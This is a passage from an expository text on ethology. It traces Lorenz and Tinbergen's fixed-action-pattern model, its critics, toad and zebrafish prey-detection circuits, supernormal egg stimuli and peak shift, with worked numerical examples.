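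The search ends when the animal meets a sign stimulus. A filter in the nervous system, the innate releasing mechanism, responds to that stimulus and to little else. It removes a block that has been holding back the energy, which then drives a stereotyped movement, the fixed action pattern. For the hawk, the last of these movements is swallowing. The movement uses up the energy, so the same stimulus has no effect for a while.

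Lorenz compared the energy to water running into a tank with a valve. In an invented example, the water level rises by 1 unit a day, and the valve opens when the level and the strength of the cue add up to 10. A perfect cue with a strength of 8 opens the valve after two days. A crude dummy with a strength of 3 opens it only after seven, and after ten days it opens without a cue. Each performance empties the tank, so even the perfect cue fails if it comes again an hour later. As in Tinbergen's threshold diagram, the animal's readiness and the strength of the cue are added together, but here readiness rises steadily with time and drops after each performance.

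Tinbergen added a hierarchy, in which a reproductive drive feeds nest-building, fighting and courtship, and nest-building in turn feeds digging and carrying. Each level has blocks, and the cues the animal meets determine which block is lifted next. For example, a hawk starts a different kind of hunt when it finds a flock of small birds than when it finds a young rabbit.

### The goose and the egg

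The standard example is a greylag goose that sees an egg just outside her nest. *The Greylag Goose* describes how she looks away from the egg and back again, moves her head towards it in several short, quick movements, and then stretches her neck out fully. She hooks her bill over the egg and draws it back with the underside of her bill. An egg does not roll straight, so she also moves her bill from side to side to stop it slipping away.

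If someone takes the egg away while a greylag goose is rolling it back to her nest, she continues to draw her empty bill towards the nest, but the side-to-side corrections stop. In *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose* (1938), Lorenz and Tinbergen used this difference to separate two components of the behaviour. The pull towards the nest is the fixed action pattern. The goose needs to see an egg to begin it but does not need one to finish it. The sideways corrections are a taxis, an orienting movement guided from moment to moment by a stimulus, in this case the touch of the egg against her bill.

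Only the pull therefore "runs to completion" as a fixed action pattern, not egg retrieval as a whole. Most useful behaviour probably needs both components, because a movement that did not adjust to the egg's position would often lose it. Lorenz (1965), in *Evolution and Modification of Behavior*, still set orienting mechanisms apart from others, since they determine the direction of a movement as well as its timing.

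### Adding cues or recognizing a whole

Lorenz's German name for the filter was *angeborenes auslösendes Schema*. He took "Schema" from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who used it to mean an animal's internal image of the releasing object. Tinbergen translated the term as "innate releasing mechanism", which changed its meaning to a structure that links a particular stimulus to a particular reaction.

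He had a good reason to avoid the idea of an image, because any image a female stickleback may have of a mate plays no evident part in laying. She follows the male to his nest by sight, but once inside she lays her eggs only after he has repeatedly thrust his snout against her. If Tinbergen removed the male once she was in the nest, he could make her lay just as well by touching her body with a trembling glass rod.

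The German ethologist Alfred Seitz studied fighting in a cichlid fish, *Astatotilapia*, and found a rule for how cues combine. Males fought crude dummies that were flat and broad from the side, glossy silver or blue, and covered in jewel-like spots. How intensely they fought depended on how many of these features a dummy had, not on which ones. Tinbergen called this the rule of heterogeneous summation, because the animal adds up stimuli of different kinds.

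The invented scores below show how this differs from recognizing a whole rival.

| Dummy | Attack if cues add | Attack if the male recognizes a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | 3 | 0 |
| Broad and glossy | 6 | 1 |
| Broad and spotted | 6 | 1 |
| Broad, glossy and spotted | 9 | 9 |

If cues add, spots contribute 3 points whether or not the dummy is glossy. If the male recognizes a whole, spots contribute only 1 point to a dull dummy but 8 to a glossy one, because they complete the whole. An experimenter therefore has to test the cues in combination as well as singly. Seitz's result resembles the middle column.

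Although separate cues simply add, Tinbergen concluded that the parts within one cue have to stand in the right relation to each other. He and his colleague Kuenen showed nestling thrushes a round cardboard "body" with two smaller "heads" attached. When the body was 4 centimetres across, the nestlings gaped more at a 1-centimetre head than at a 3-centimetre one. When the body was 8 centimetres across, they gaped at the larger head. Their response therefore depended on the size of the head relative to the body. Sticklebacks likewise respond much less to a model with a red back than to one with a red belly.

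Different cues from the same object can trigger conflicting responses. Herring gulls will sit on blue, yellow, black or white eggs, but they throw red objects out of the nest. When Tinbergen gave a gull a red wooden egg of normal size and shape, she repeatedly started to sit down, then broke off and pecked at it. If she managed to sit, she settled, because she was now responding to the feel of the egg rather than its colour. Lorenz had seen a duck run to rescue a duckling of another species when it gave its distress call, then kill it when she saw its markings. These cases are hard to explain if the bird first decides what the object is and then acts accordingly.

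### Responses without a cue

Lorenz had a tame starling that he always fed by hand. It would move its eyes as if following an insect, fly up, snap at the air, return to its perch, beat its bill sideways as if killing prey, and swallow, though Lorenz could find no insect. He called such behaviour a vacuum activity. Male ring doves that live alone provide another example. As their isolation continues, they court a pigeon of another kind, then a human hand, and finally empty space.

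The tank model accounts for this sequence well. As the energy rises, the threshold falls, until the energy breaks through without a cue. Lorenz also used vacuum activities to argue against psychologists he called purposivists, who explained behaviour by the goals animals pursue. As Brigandt (2004) reconstructs the argument in *The Instinct Concept of the Early Konrad Lorenz*, the starling performed its movements where they could not achieve their usual goal, so the goal could not have caused them.

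Lorenz explained nest-building in the same way, as a series of triggered responses that produces a nest even if the bird has no idea of one. The bird sees a twig and grasps it. Having the twig in its bill triggers the movement that works it into the nest, and the bird is then ready to respond to the next twig.

Vacuum activities were also a problem for Lorenz's own thinking. Until 1937 he leaned towards the theory that an instinct is a chain of reflexes, in which each movement provides the stimulus for the next. But a reflex needs a stimulus to start it, and vacuum activities occur without one. The physiologist Erich von Holst offered an alternative. He had isolated an earthworm's nerve cord from all sensory input and found that it still sent out volleys of impulses, with the same timing as the waves of contraction in a crawling worm. Lorenz later recalled that von Holst had convinced him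 at their first meeting, in February 1936. Brigandt shows that it took more than a year, since von Holst was still criticizing the reflex language in Lorenz's drafts in April 1937.

The earthworm is good evidence that a nervous system can produce an organized rhythm without outside stimulation, but not that energy for the rhythm accumulates while the worm lies still. The starling is weaker evidence than it looks, because an observer can rarely be sure that there was no stimulus, and a speck of dust might have been enough. Hens on wire floors, for instance, make dust-bathing movements without any dust, but they often do so beside the feed trough, where they can rake their bills through the food.

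### Lehrman on "innate"

The American psychologist Daniel Lehrman published the best-known attack on the model in 1953. He objected mainly to dividing behaviour into innate and learned parts. Lorenz held that instinctive movements do not change with experience. If a movement improved as a bird grew up, he thought it might have matured as an organ does, without learning. If a sequence of behaviour was flexible, he inferred that it had learned links between rigid ones.

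The evidence for innate movements came mostly from animals raised without some particular experience. The biologist Grohmann, for example, kept young pigeons in tubes too narrow for them to flap their wings. When he released them at the age when pigeons normally fly, they flew as well as birds that had been free to flap.

This shows that pigeons do not need to practise flapping, but other experience may still play a part in the development of flight, because the experiment removed only one kind. Beer (1964), in the second part of *Ethology*, gives the example of chimpanzees, which become afraid of snakes at a certain age even if they have never seen one or watched another animal react to one. Chimpanzees that have been prevented from learning to see do not show this fear at the usual age. So a response that needs no experience of snakes may depend on a great deal of other experience, even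 if one could object that an animal obviously has to see a snake before it can fear it.

Lehrman and his allies thought that the word "innate" discouraged people from looking for such influences. The psychologist Frank Beach pointed out that it only means "not learned", which is not much use without a clear account of learning. He added that people tended to be most confident that a behaviour was innate when they had studied its development least. The difficulty gave Verplanck (1955) the title of a paper, *Since Learned Behavior Is Innate, and Vice Versa, What Now?*

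Lorenz replied in 1961 that behaviour which fits an animal's environment must have acquired that fit either from natural selection acting on the animal's ancestors or from the animal's own experience. A male jumping spider has to perform his courtship dance correctly the first time, or the female will eat him. He cannot learn it by trial and error, so Lorenz concluded that the information must lie in his genes. Beer answered that Lorenz had explained what the spider's development has to achieve but not how. Both points can be right. Selection can explain why the dance is reliable, but researchers still have to study young spiders to find out how it develops so reliably.

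By 1955 Tinbergen had conceded that "innate" could describe only differences between animals. If herring gull and laughing gull chicks grew up in identical conditions and still pecked at different bills, that difference would be innate in this sense, though experience could still have shaped the pecking of both. Lorenz never gave up his stricter division between the innate and the learned.

### Hinde on stored energy

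The British zoologist Robert Hinde criticized the other half of the model in a series of papers from 1956 on. Nerve cells carry impulses, but they do not store them and release them later, as a tank does with water. Lorenz could reply that the tank was only an analogy, so Hinde's behavioural evidence matters more.

If a single drive controls a behaviour, different measures of that behaviour should rise and fall together. An animal with a strong drive should respond sooner, more often, for longer and to weaker stimuli. Hinde found that these measures often agreed poorly. Beer found the same problem in incubating gulls, where two measures of readiness to sit could give conflicting results.

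Responses also wane in several ways, whereas a tank empties in only one. Hinde repeatedly showed chaffinches the stimuli that make them mob a predator. To explain how their response changed, he had to propose separate effects lasting seconds, minutes and weeks. Some strengthened the response, and some applied only to the stimulus the birds had just seen.

Other researchers found that many sequences end when the animal reaches a certain situation, rather than when it performs a certain act. The gull with the red egg, for example, settled when she felt the egg beneath her. Ethologists began to replace "drive" with "tendency", which means only how likely an animal is to do something in a given situation. "Tendency" is a safer term but explains less, because attributing a gull's sitting to a strong tendency to sit only restates that she is likely to sit.

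### How fixed is the movement?

Tinbergen noted in 1948 that most responses to releasers vary in intensity. Wolfgang Schleidt addressed this variability in *How "Fixed" is the Fixed Action Pattern?* (1974). One way to measure how much a movement varies is to divide the standard deviation of a measurement, such as its duration, by the average. If a goose's pull lasts 2 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds, its duration varies by 10 per cent. No particular percentage separates fixed movements from flexible ones. The American ethologist George Barlow proposed the name "modal action pattern" for a movement that varies around a recognizable most common form.

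A separate objection concerns feedback. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt studied flies, which turn to follow stripes that move around them. When a fly turns on its own, it also sees the stripes move but does not react. One explanation was that the fly switches off the reflex while it moves. The researchers turned a fly's head upside down and glued it in place, which reversed the stripes' apparent motion. If the fly had switched off the reflex, this should have made no difference. Instead, the fly spun in circles until exhausted.

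They concluded that a fly compares what it sees with what it should see given its own movement. If the fly turns 10 degrees to the right, it should see the stripes move 10 degrees to the left, but with its head reversed it sees them move 10 degrees to the right. It reacts to the 20-degree difference by turning further right, which increases the difference.

Feedback may also explain why the goose keeps pulling after the egg is gone. *Fixed Action Pattern*, an online simulation, shows that a system which controls its movement by feedback can keep moving in the same way when the thing it controls suddenly disappears. This does not show that geese work like this, but it does mean that removing the egg cannot reveal whether the goose is using feedback or making a fixed movement. A better test would be to make the egg harder to pull, because the goose should then pull harder only if it is monitoring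 its progress.

### Present usage

Biologists have largely given up reaction-specific energy as a description of the nervous system, and the idea that a single drive underlies all the acts that serve one function. They still find that animals respond to a few features of a situation, that the effects of these features often add up, and that an animal's readiness to respond changes. They also still use the old names, though more loosely. Dewey (2007) lists "fixed action pattern", "motor program" and "instinctive behavior" as names for much the same thing.

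The innate releasing mechanism is now studied mainly by physiologists, who look for the nerve cells that filter the stimuli. In a 2019 review, Bernhard Ronacher describes both the mechanism and the fixed action pattern as concepts that have driven research on how grasshoppers and their relatives communicate by sound.

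## Nerve cells that detect the cue

If the innate releasing mechanism is a real filter, some nerve cells between an animal's eyes and its muscles should respond to the sign stimulus and to little else. Physiologists found the first strong candidates in frogs, which hunt by sight. A frog will leap at any small object that moves like an insect or a worm, but it will starve when surrounded by food that doesn't move.

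### The frog's optic nerve

About half a million fibres in a frog's optic nerve carry signals from the eye to the brain. Each fibre responds to events in one part of the scene, its receptive field. Earlier physiologists had mapped these fields with spots of light and sorted the fibres by whether they fired when a spot came on, went off, or both. Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, suspected that spots were too simple to reveal what the fibres detect. They placed a frog in front of a grey metal hemisphere, moved small objects over the inner surface with a magnet on the outside, and recorded from single fibres.

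Some fibres fired when a sharp edge lay in their receptive field, some only when an edge was moving, and some when the light dimmed. The researchers were most impressed by a group they named net convexity detectors, which responded to small dark objects. Such a fibre fired as an object up to 3 degrees wide, somewhat more than a thumb's width at arm's length, crossed its field, and it kept firing if the object stopped there. A tenth of a second of darkness stopped the firing, which did not resume when the light returned.

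These fibres did not respond to many other things. A dark square 8 degrees wide had no effect on a fibre with a 7-degree field if a straight edge entered first, but a strong effect if a corner did. Objects lighter than the background had almost no effect. When the researchers waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye, the fibre did not fire. It fired strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

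Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". The name fits the results with the photograph better than those with the square, since the corner of a large square is not much like a bug. The frogs lay motionless, so the recordings could not show whether the firing leads to a snap. The recordings did show that the eye does a good deal of filtering before any signal reaches the brain.

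The fibres end in the optic tectum, the main visual area of a frog's brain. Each of the four types has its own layer, and each layer forms a map of the visual field. About three months after the researchers cut an optic nerve, the fibres had grown back to the right places and layers.

### Worms and anti-worms

The German zoologist Jörg-Peter Ewert looked for the filter in the brain. He began studying common toads in the early 1960s and summarizes the work in *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*. A toad that notices prey first turns towards it, so Ewert moved black shapes in a circle around a toad and counted its turns. A bar moving lengthwise, as a worm does, drew many turns, but the same bar set at right angles to its path, which he called an anti-worm, drew few.

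Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim (1978), in *Question of Prey Feature Detectors*, report results for 20 toads. They started with a square with sides of 2.5 millimetres, 7 centimetres from the toad's eye, and lengthened it in steps up to ten times its original size. Lengthening it along the direction of movement made the toads turn more often, within limits, while lengthening it across that direction made them turn less and less.

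The cue is the relation between the bar's shape and its direction of movement. A worm and an anti-worm have the same area, colour and speed, so none of these can explain the difference in response. The bar's orientation alone cannot explain it either, because a horizontal bar becomes an anti-worm when it moves up or down. Nestling thrushes also respond to a relation, the size of the head relative to the body.

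When toads see an anti-worm, they become motionless and sometimes crouch defensively, according to *Neurochemical Coding of a Behavioral Circuit Breaker*. If a worm and an anti-worm appear together, the toads make no move towards the worm, which suggests that the anti-worm actively suppresses hunting.

The preference does not seem to depend on experience with prey. Toad tadpoles, which eat plants, do not show it, but young toads show it after metamorphosis, before they have caught anything. The preference is strongest in common toads and weakest in water frogs, so Ewert's results may not apply fully to the frogs that Lettvin and colleagues used.

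### Excitation and inhibition

Ewert and colleagues looked for cells with the same preference by recording from the retina, the tectum and the pretectum, a neighbouring region that also receives fibres from the eye. One type of cell in the tectum, T5.2, responded much more to worms than to anti-worms.

Ewert proposed that T5.2 cells combine excitation and inhibition. The excitation comes from other tectal cells, called T5.1, which respond to length along the direction of movement. The inhibition comes from pretectal cells, called TH3, which respond to extent across it. A simple formula for the idea is

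*R* = *a* × *l* − *b* × *q*,

where *R* is the firing of the T5.2 cell, *l* is the object's length along the movement, *q* is its extent across the movement, and *a* and *b* are the strengths of excitation and inhibition. If the result is negative, the cell is silent and *R* is 0.

In the invented example below, *a* is 3, *b* is 1, and the unit of length is the side of the small square. Extra length eventually stops helping, so *l* counts only up to 4.

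| Object | Length along movement | Extent across movement | Firing | Firing without inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Worm | 4 | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| Anti-worm | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Medium square | 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Large square | 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

For the worm, the excitation is 3 × 4 = 12 and the inhibition is 1 × 1 = 1, which leaves 11. For the anti-worm, the excitation is 3 and the inhibition is 4, so the cell does not fire. The response to the medium square falls between these two, as responses to squares do in tests of real toads and their T5.2 cells. The large square gets no response because its inhibition keeps growing after its excitation has levelled off. Real toads tend to avoid large moving objects.

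In Tinbergen's sum, every feature brought the animal closer to responding. In Ewert's circuit, a feature can also count against a response, so an object with plenty of the right feature may still fail to trigger one because it has too much of the wrong feature.

### Testing the circuit

Ewert and colleagues compared how the toads' turning and their nerve cells' firing changed as a bar grew longer. A correlation of 1 means that the two curves have the same shape. For anti-worms, the correlation between turning and firing was 0.9 for T5.2 cells, 0.5 for T5.1 cells and 0.2 for TH3 cells. For worms, it was 0.9 for every type of cell, so the correlations differed between cell types only for anti-worms.

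This is weaker support for T5.2 than it may seem. One type of retinal cell reached 0.8 for anti-worms, and a lead of 0.1 means little when the curves are based on only five bar lengths. Ewert and colleagues thought that the sorting begins in the retina. None of the 18 T5.2 cells responded only to worms. The toads in the recordings were paralysed, so the researchers had to compare the cell responses of some toads with the behaviour of others.

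Ewert's group later recorded from T5.2 cells in freely moving toads. When a worm entered a cell's receptive field, the cell's firing rose steeply, and the toad turned just after the peak. Another cell, whose field lay straight ahead, fired rapidly before the toad snapped and stopped firing during the snap. An anti-worm triggered only one or two impulses, and the toad stayed where it was.

The tectal cells of these free toads also responded to an object's real size, adjusting for distance within limits, as hunting toads do. A 2.5-millimetre square covers about 2 degrees of the toad's view from 7 centimetres away but only 1 degree from 14 centimetres, and retinal cells respond to the size in degrees. The toad's cue is therefore more than a pattern of a certain size on the retina.

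To test whether inhibition produces the preference, the researchers destroyed part of the pretectum while recording from a T5.2 cell on the same side. The cell then fired in strong bursts in response to an anti-worm, and the toad turned to hunt it. Toads with this damage treat anything that moves as prey and no longer flee. Destroying tissue with an electric current can also cut fibres that pass through it, but kainic acid, which kills cells and spares such fibres, had the same effect.

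The last column of the table shows what the formula predicts when *b* is 0. Every object now excites the cell, as in the damaged toads, but the worm still gets four times the response of the anti-worm. Ewert and colleagues measured selectivity by dividing the difference between these two responses by their sum, so that 1 means a response to the worm alone and 0 means no preference. In the example, the index falls from 1 to 0.6, whereas the real toads lost the distinction altogether. Ewert's account suggests that this is because the pretectum also stops excitation from building up as it spreads through the tectum. Without that limit, even a weak input might grow into a full response.

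A weak current in the tectum near the T5.2 cells makes a toad turn or snap when there is nothing to catch, and a current in the pretectum triggers avoidance or escape. These experiments are better evidence of cause than recordings are, although the current excites many cells, not just the T5.2 cells. The T5.2 cells send fibres to the part of the brain that controls the jaw and tongue muscles, so they could trigger snapping.

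A single T5.2 cell could not aim the tongue, because its receptive field is about 25 degrees wide. Wang and Arbib (1991) point out that the fields of neighbouring cells overlap, so several cells respond to the same worm. Together they can locate it much more precisely, just as several large circles on a map can intersect in a small area.

Some researchers studying salamanders proposed a simpler arrangement, in which a few types of retinal fibre feed separate pathways that run through the tectum to the motor centres. Most of the filtering would then happen in the eye. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that toads with intact eyes hunted anti-worms after damage to the pretectum.

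### Readiness and learning

In toads, some of the changes in readiness that Lorenz attributed to stored energy are changes in the filter. When a toad occasionally ignores a worm, its T5.2 cells fire only weakly, though still more than they do for an anti-worm. The cells also respond very weakly in toads that have eaten their fill, and in hungry toads during the mating season. Cervantes-Pérez (2000), in *Neuronal Multiple Temporal Scales*, lists season, lack of food and how experimenters keep the toads before a test among the influences on hunting.

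The striatum, a forebrain region that inhibits the pretectum, probably helps control attention. Since the pretectum inhibits the tectum, activity in the striatum should release the tectum from inhibition. Electrically stimulating the striatum can make an inattentive toad respond to prey, but does not make it hunt when no prey is in sight. A toad with a damaged striatum ignores prey.

Learning can also change the filter. A toad that is repeatedly offered mealworms by hand comes to treat large moving objects, including the hand, as prey. Ewert reports that damage to another part of the forebrain, the ventromedial pallium, abolishes this learned response and restores the original preference for worms, so the unlearned filter had evidently survived the learning. Experience can also narrow what toads hunt, as when they learn to avoid bees.

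### Hunting zebrafish and fleeing flies

Zebrafish larvae are small and transparent, so researchers can watch activity across much of the brain. *Eyes Wide Open* (2025) describes how the larvae hunt from about four days after fertilization, without having to learn how. A larva turns towards single-celled prey such as a paramecium with flicks of its tail, swims closer and then darts forward to engulf it. A moving spot of ultraviolet light can set off the eye movements and strike used in hunting, even when a gel holds the larva's body still.

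The fish begins a hunt by turning both eyes inwards. *Subsets of extraocular motoneurons produce kinematically distinct saccades during hunting and exploration* (2025) traces part of the circuit behind this movement. Certain pretectal cells start a hunt when researchers activate them with light. Electron-microscope images of 12 cells from this region show connections to hindbrain cells and to motor neurons that turn the eyes. These connections help explain how the command to hunt reaches the eye muscles, but not how the fish recognizes its prey.

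*Eat, flee, freeze* (2025) notes that activating the command cells makes a fish hunt, but that these cells do not respond when prey appears. An experimenter who looked only for cells tuned to prey would miss them.

In *The visuomotor transformations underlying target-directed behavior*, Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2025) examined hunting, freezing and escape together. In the tectum they found sensory cells, which respond to what the fish sees, and sensorimotor cells, whose activity is closely tied to what the fish does. Some sensory cells responded both to prey and to a sweeping object that makes larvae freeze, so their firing alone cannot determine whether the fish hunts or freezes. The researchers suggest that pretectal cells give the tectum more information about prey.

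Pretectal and tectal cells involved in hunting remained correlated after a statistical correction for the activity of other cells. This makes a connection between them plausible but does not prove that one group drives the other. The pretectum also seems to have different effects in toads and zebrafish, since damaging it makes toads hunt more, while activating some of its cells makes zebrafish hunt. Both results could be right because the pretectum contains several groups of cells.

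Hunger may affect the visual stages of the circuit in fish too. *The tectal melanocortin system modulates energy-dependent visual avoidance behavior in zebrafish* (2026) reports that cells which curb feeding when energy is plentiful send fibres from the hypothalamus directly to the tectum. The researchers found these fibres in every seven-day-old larva they imaged. Hunger could affect hunting through this route, but the study concerns how fish avoid things they see and does not show an effect on hunting.

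Fruit flies escape from objects that loom, or expand in the fly's view as they approach. A pair of large nerve cells, the giant fibres, can trigger a very fast take-off. In 2017, von Reyn and colleagues removed one type of visual cell that feeds the giant fibres and found that these cells signal how fast the image is expanding. Other inputs signal how large the image has become. Each giant fibre adds the two signals, which is close to Tinbergen's sum but within a single cell. An object that approaches quickly can therefore trigger a take-off while its image is still fairly small.

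The filter therefore exists in these animals, but it seldom works in a single stage. In toads, the eye begins the sorting, the tectum and pretectum refine it, and the forebrain adjusts it. Lorenz and Tinbergen were right that nerve cells can select a few features of a scene without prior experience of them, but the same cells also show some of the effects of appetite, attention and learning that their model placed elsewhere.

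### What tuning leaves open

A cell's tuning describes which stimuli make it fire. T5.2 cells fire at worm-like bars, so one could say the toad is after worms, food, or things that are long in the direction they move. All three descriptions fit the recordings because the experimenters varied the object's shape but not what the toad gained by catching it. Philosophers disagree about what a frog's visual cells represent for much the same reason.

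Ewert defines prey as whatever toads try to catch, so a black bar counts as prey if toads hunt it. T5.2 cells match this category well, but calling them prey detectors does not settle whether the category has anything to do with eating from the toad's point of view.

Ewert's tests with reversed contrast illustrate the difficulty. When a black worm moves across a white background, toads snap at its front, which is a good way to catch a real worm. When a white worm moves across a black background, they snap at its rear and usually miss. A black worm darkens the background as it advances and a white one leaves darkness behind it, so in both cases the toads aim where the scene is getting darker. One can describe the toad as trying to catch the worm and misjudging where the white one is, or as aiming at a darkening edge and hitting it both times. The firing of the T5.2 cells shifts from front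 to rear in the same way, which is compatible with either description.

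## Why exaggerated stimuli can beat the natural ones

A toad turns more often towards a black bar as the bar grows longer, up to a limit. When a response increases with a feature such as length, the animal may respond most strongly to an object more extreme than any it meets in nature. The gull chick's red rod is a famous example, but the most thorough experiments used eggs. Many ground-nesting birds will roll a stray egg, or a dummy egg, back into the nest and sit on it.

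### Birds that prefer the wrong egg

The ringed plover lays light brown eggs with dark brown speckles. In 1937, Koehler and Zagarus offered plovers dummy eggs with black speckles on a white background, and the birds preferred the dummies to normal eggs. Ghirlanda and Enquist, in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* (1999), point out that Koehler and Zagarus did not try other combinations of background and speckle color. The dummies had a lighter background, darker speckles and a stronger contrast between the two, and any of these could have made them attractive.

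Tinbergen gave oystercatchers a choice between an egg of normal oystercatcher size, one the size of a herring gull's, and one twice as long as the gull's. They usually chose the largest, although an oystercatcher can hardly sit on an egg that big. Ross-Smith lists greylag geese and pied flycatchers among other birds that prefer eggs of an abnormal size or colour.

These tests show that a bird can prefer an abnormal egg, but not how much each feature contributes. The Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen's, and his group at Groningen spent more than twenty years measuring that. *L’univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)* (Ruwet, 1999) counts twelve breeding seasons of work on herring gulls between 1951 and 1974. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, Baerends decorated about two hundred dummy eggs and also made glass, square and giant ones.

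### Measuring a preference against a habit

The researchers placed two dummies side by side on the rim of a nest and noted which one the returning gull rolled in first. But many gulls favour one side of the nest, so a gull that usually starts on the left may take the left-hand dummy even if it would otherwise prefer the other.

Baerends used this habit to measure how strongly the gull responded to different features of a dummy. He could put the same kind of dummy on both sides and enlarge the one on the unfavoured side until the gull chose it. The extra size needed showed how strong the habit was, and he could then test whether differences in colour, speckling or shape also overcame it.

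Suppose, in an invented example, that a gull always takes the left of two identical brown dummies, and switches to the right one only if it is at least 20 per cent larger. If the right one is green, it needs to be only 5 per cent larger. Being green then affects the gull's choice about as much as being 14 per cent larger, since 1.05 × 1.14 is roughly 1.20.

Gulls preferred larger dummies to smaller ones, even when the dummies were much larger than a real egg. They also preferred speckled dummies to plain ones and green to the natural brownish colour. These effects largely added up, so green increased a dummy's appeal by about as much whether the dummy was large or small. Seitz had found the same pattern with the features of a rival cichlid.

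Exaggeration did not always help. Gulls consistently chose the lighter of two grey dummies, but they did not reliably prefer a white one to darker shades. Shape also worked differently from size. Square dummies were unpopular and gulls would not retrieve a flat one, but they found a big dummy with rounded corners very attractive.

According to the museum account from the University of Groningen, the gulls cared little about dots or colour, which seems to conflict with the preferences for speckles and green. Both can be true if colour and speckling matter less than size and shape. A gull may retrieve a single dummy egg whatever its colour, yet still choose the green one when offered two.

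Other birds are also fairly tolerant of unusual egg shapes. Science Trends' *The Push-Me-Pull-Me Allure Of Bird Eggs* describes tests in which birds retrieved wooden cubes and cylinders, some covered with photographs of coot egg markings, 30 to 50 per cent of the time. They retrieved real eggs more often, so shape mattered, but many individuals accepted a cube.

Baerends and his colleague Drent published the results in *The Herring Gull and its Egg* (1982). A contemporary review describes the subject as the gulls' preferences for egg-like objects rather than their recognition of eggs. A gull may roll in the larger dummy first without taking it for a better egg, or for an egg at all. Gulls may also have less need than some other birds to recognize eggs by sight. Noble and Lehrman, in *Egg Recognition by the Laughing Gull*, cite Tinbergen's conclusion that terns returning to their nests rely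 on the sight of the eggs much more than herring gulls or ringed plovers do.

### Flickering wings

Exaggeration can also apply to movement. The male silver-washed fritillary, an orange butterfly, chases females in flight. As a female beats her wings, the male sees the orange of her wings appear and disappear. Magnus (1958) imitated this flicker with moving models and varied its speed. Males responded more strongly as the flicker sped up beyond what a female's wings can produce, up to roughly the speed at which a butterfly's eye can no longer separate the flashes.

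If so, the upper limit is set by the male's eye, not by any trait of the female. His response doesn't seem to be tuned to the actual speed of her wingbeats. He responds more strongly to faster flicker, and a female in flight is usually the fastest-flickering orange object around.

Males also preferred a plain orange paper model to real females with their usual markings, so a model can work by exaggerating one feature and leaving out another. At least some of the butterfly's colour preferences may come from experience. *Butterflies as Signal Receivers* (Freeman, 1998) describes one colour preference in this species as not genetically determined, though this finding does not concern flicker.

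### Peak shift

A response gradient is a curve that shows how strongly an animal responds as one feature varies. The egg and butterfly experiments show that the curve can peak away from the feature's average value in natural objects, so natural selection has not always fitted it exactly to them. Laboratory work on learning suggests one reason.

In 1959, the psychologist Hanson trained pigeons to peck for food at a key lit with light of 550 nanometres, a yellowish green. Some pigeons also learned that pecking at a slightly different wavelength got them nothing. When he tested them with a range of colours, these birds pecked most at a colour on the other side of 550 nanometres from the unrewarded one. Psychologists call this peak shift. The closer the unrewarded colour was to the rewarded one, the further the peak moved.

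The classic explanation, which the American psychologist Kenneth Spence proposed in 1937, is that the pigeon learns two opposing tendencies. Reward creates a tendency to respond, which is strongest for the rewarded stimulus and weaker for stimuli less like it. The absence of reward creates a tendency not to respond, which is strongest for the unrewarded stimulus and weakens in the same way. The pigeon's response to each stimulus reflects the difference between the two tendencies.

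Suppose that the rewarded stimulus has the value 10 on some scale and the unrewarded one has the value 8. Excitation is a bell curve centred on 10 with a height of 1, and inhibition is a bell curve centred on 8 with a height of 0.6. Both have a standard deviation of 2. The net response to a stimulus *x* is then

*R*(*x*) = exp(−(*x* − 10)²/8) − 0.6 × exp(−(*x* − 8)²/8).

| Stimulus | Excitation | Inhibition | Net response |
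|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 9 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 10.7 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| 12 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

The net response peaks near 10.7, although the animal has never been rewarded at that value. A bell curve is almost flat at its top, so moving from 10 to 10.7 loses only 0.06 of excitation. The inhibition curve is steep there, so the same step removes 0.12 of inhibition. Further out, excitation falls quickly and little inhibition is left to remove, so a stimulus of 12 draws a weaker response than the rewarded one.

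The same sum reproduces Hanson's finding about distance. If the inhibition is centred on 5 instead of 8, hardly any of it reaches 10, and the peak moves only to about 10.1. The sum also fits an experiment by Jenkins and Harrison (1960), who rewarded pigeons for responding to a 1,000-hertz tone but not to silence. Silence is no more like a low tone than a high one, so it doesn't inhibit responses to one more than the other, and the pigeons showed no peak shift.

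Peak shift of this kind is usually modest. In the example, the best stimulus draws only about a tenth more response than the rewarded one. *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* (2023) reports a weak version in bumblebees, which responded about equally to the rewarded stimulus and to a new one further from the unrewarded stimulus. Such a small shift could explain a preference for a slightly unusual colour, but not an oystercatcher's preference for a gigantic egg.

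Adding and subtracting bell curves also fails to predict the results of some experiments. Kalish and Guttman (1957) rewarded pigeons for pecking at two colours with wavelengths only 10 nanometres apart. Two bell curves that close together should add up to a much higher peak between them. The pigeons pecked most at colours in between, but only slightly more than at the rewarded colours.

### Curves that keep rising

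In the worked example, the response must eventually fall because every bell curve does, but many gradients for loudness and brightness keep rising. Huff, Sherman and Cohn (1975) trained one group of rats to respond to a noise of 87 decibels but not to one of 78, and another group the other way round. The first group responded even more to noises louder than 87 decibels, and the second to noises quieter than 78. The rats therefore preferred noises further from the unrewarded one, rather than louder noises in general.

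Ghirlanda and Enquist explain both shapes of curve by looking at how stimuli act on the sense organs. They describe each stimulus as a list of numbers, one for the activity of each receptor cell. To find the overlap between two stimuli, they multiply the two activities of each cell and add up the products. An animal should respond more to a new stimulus *s* the larger the difference

*d*(*s*) = overlap of *s* with the rewarded stimulus − overlap of *s* with the unrewarded one.

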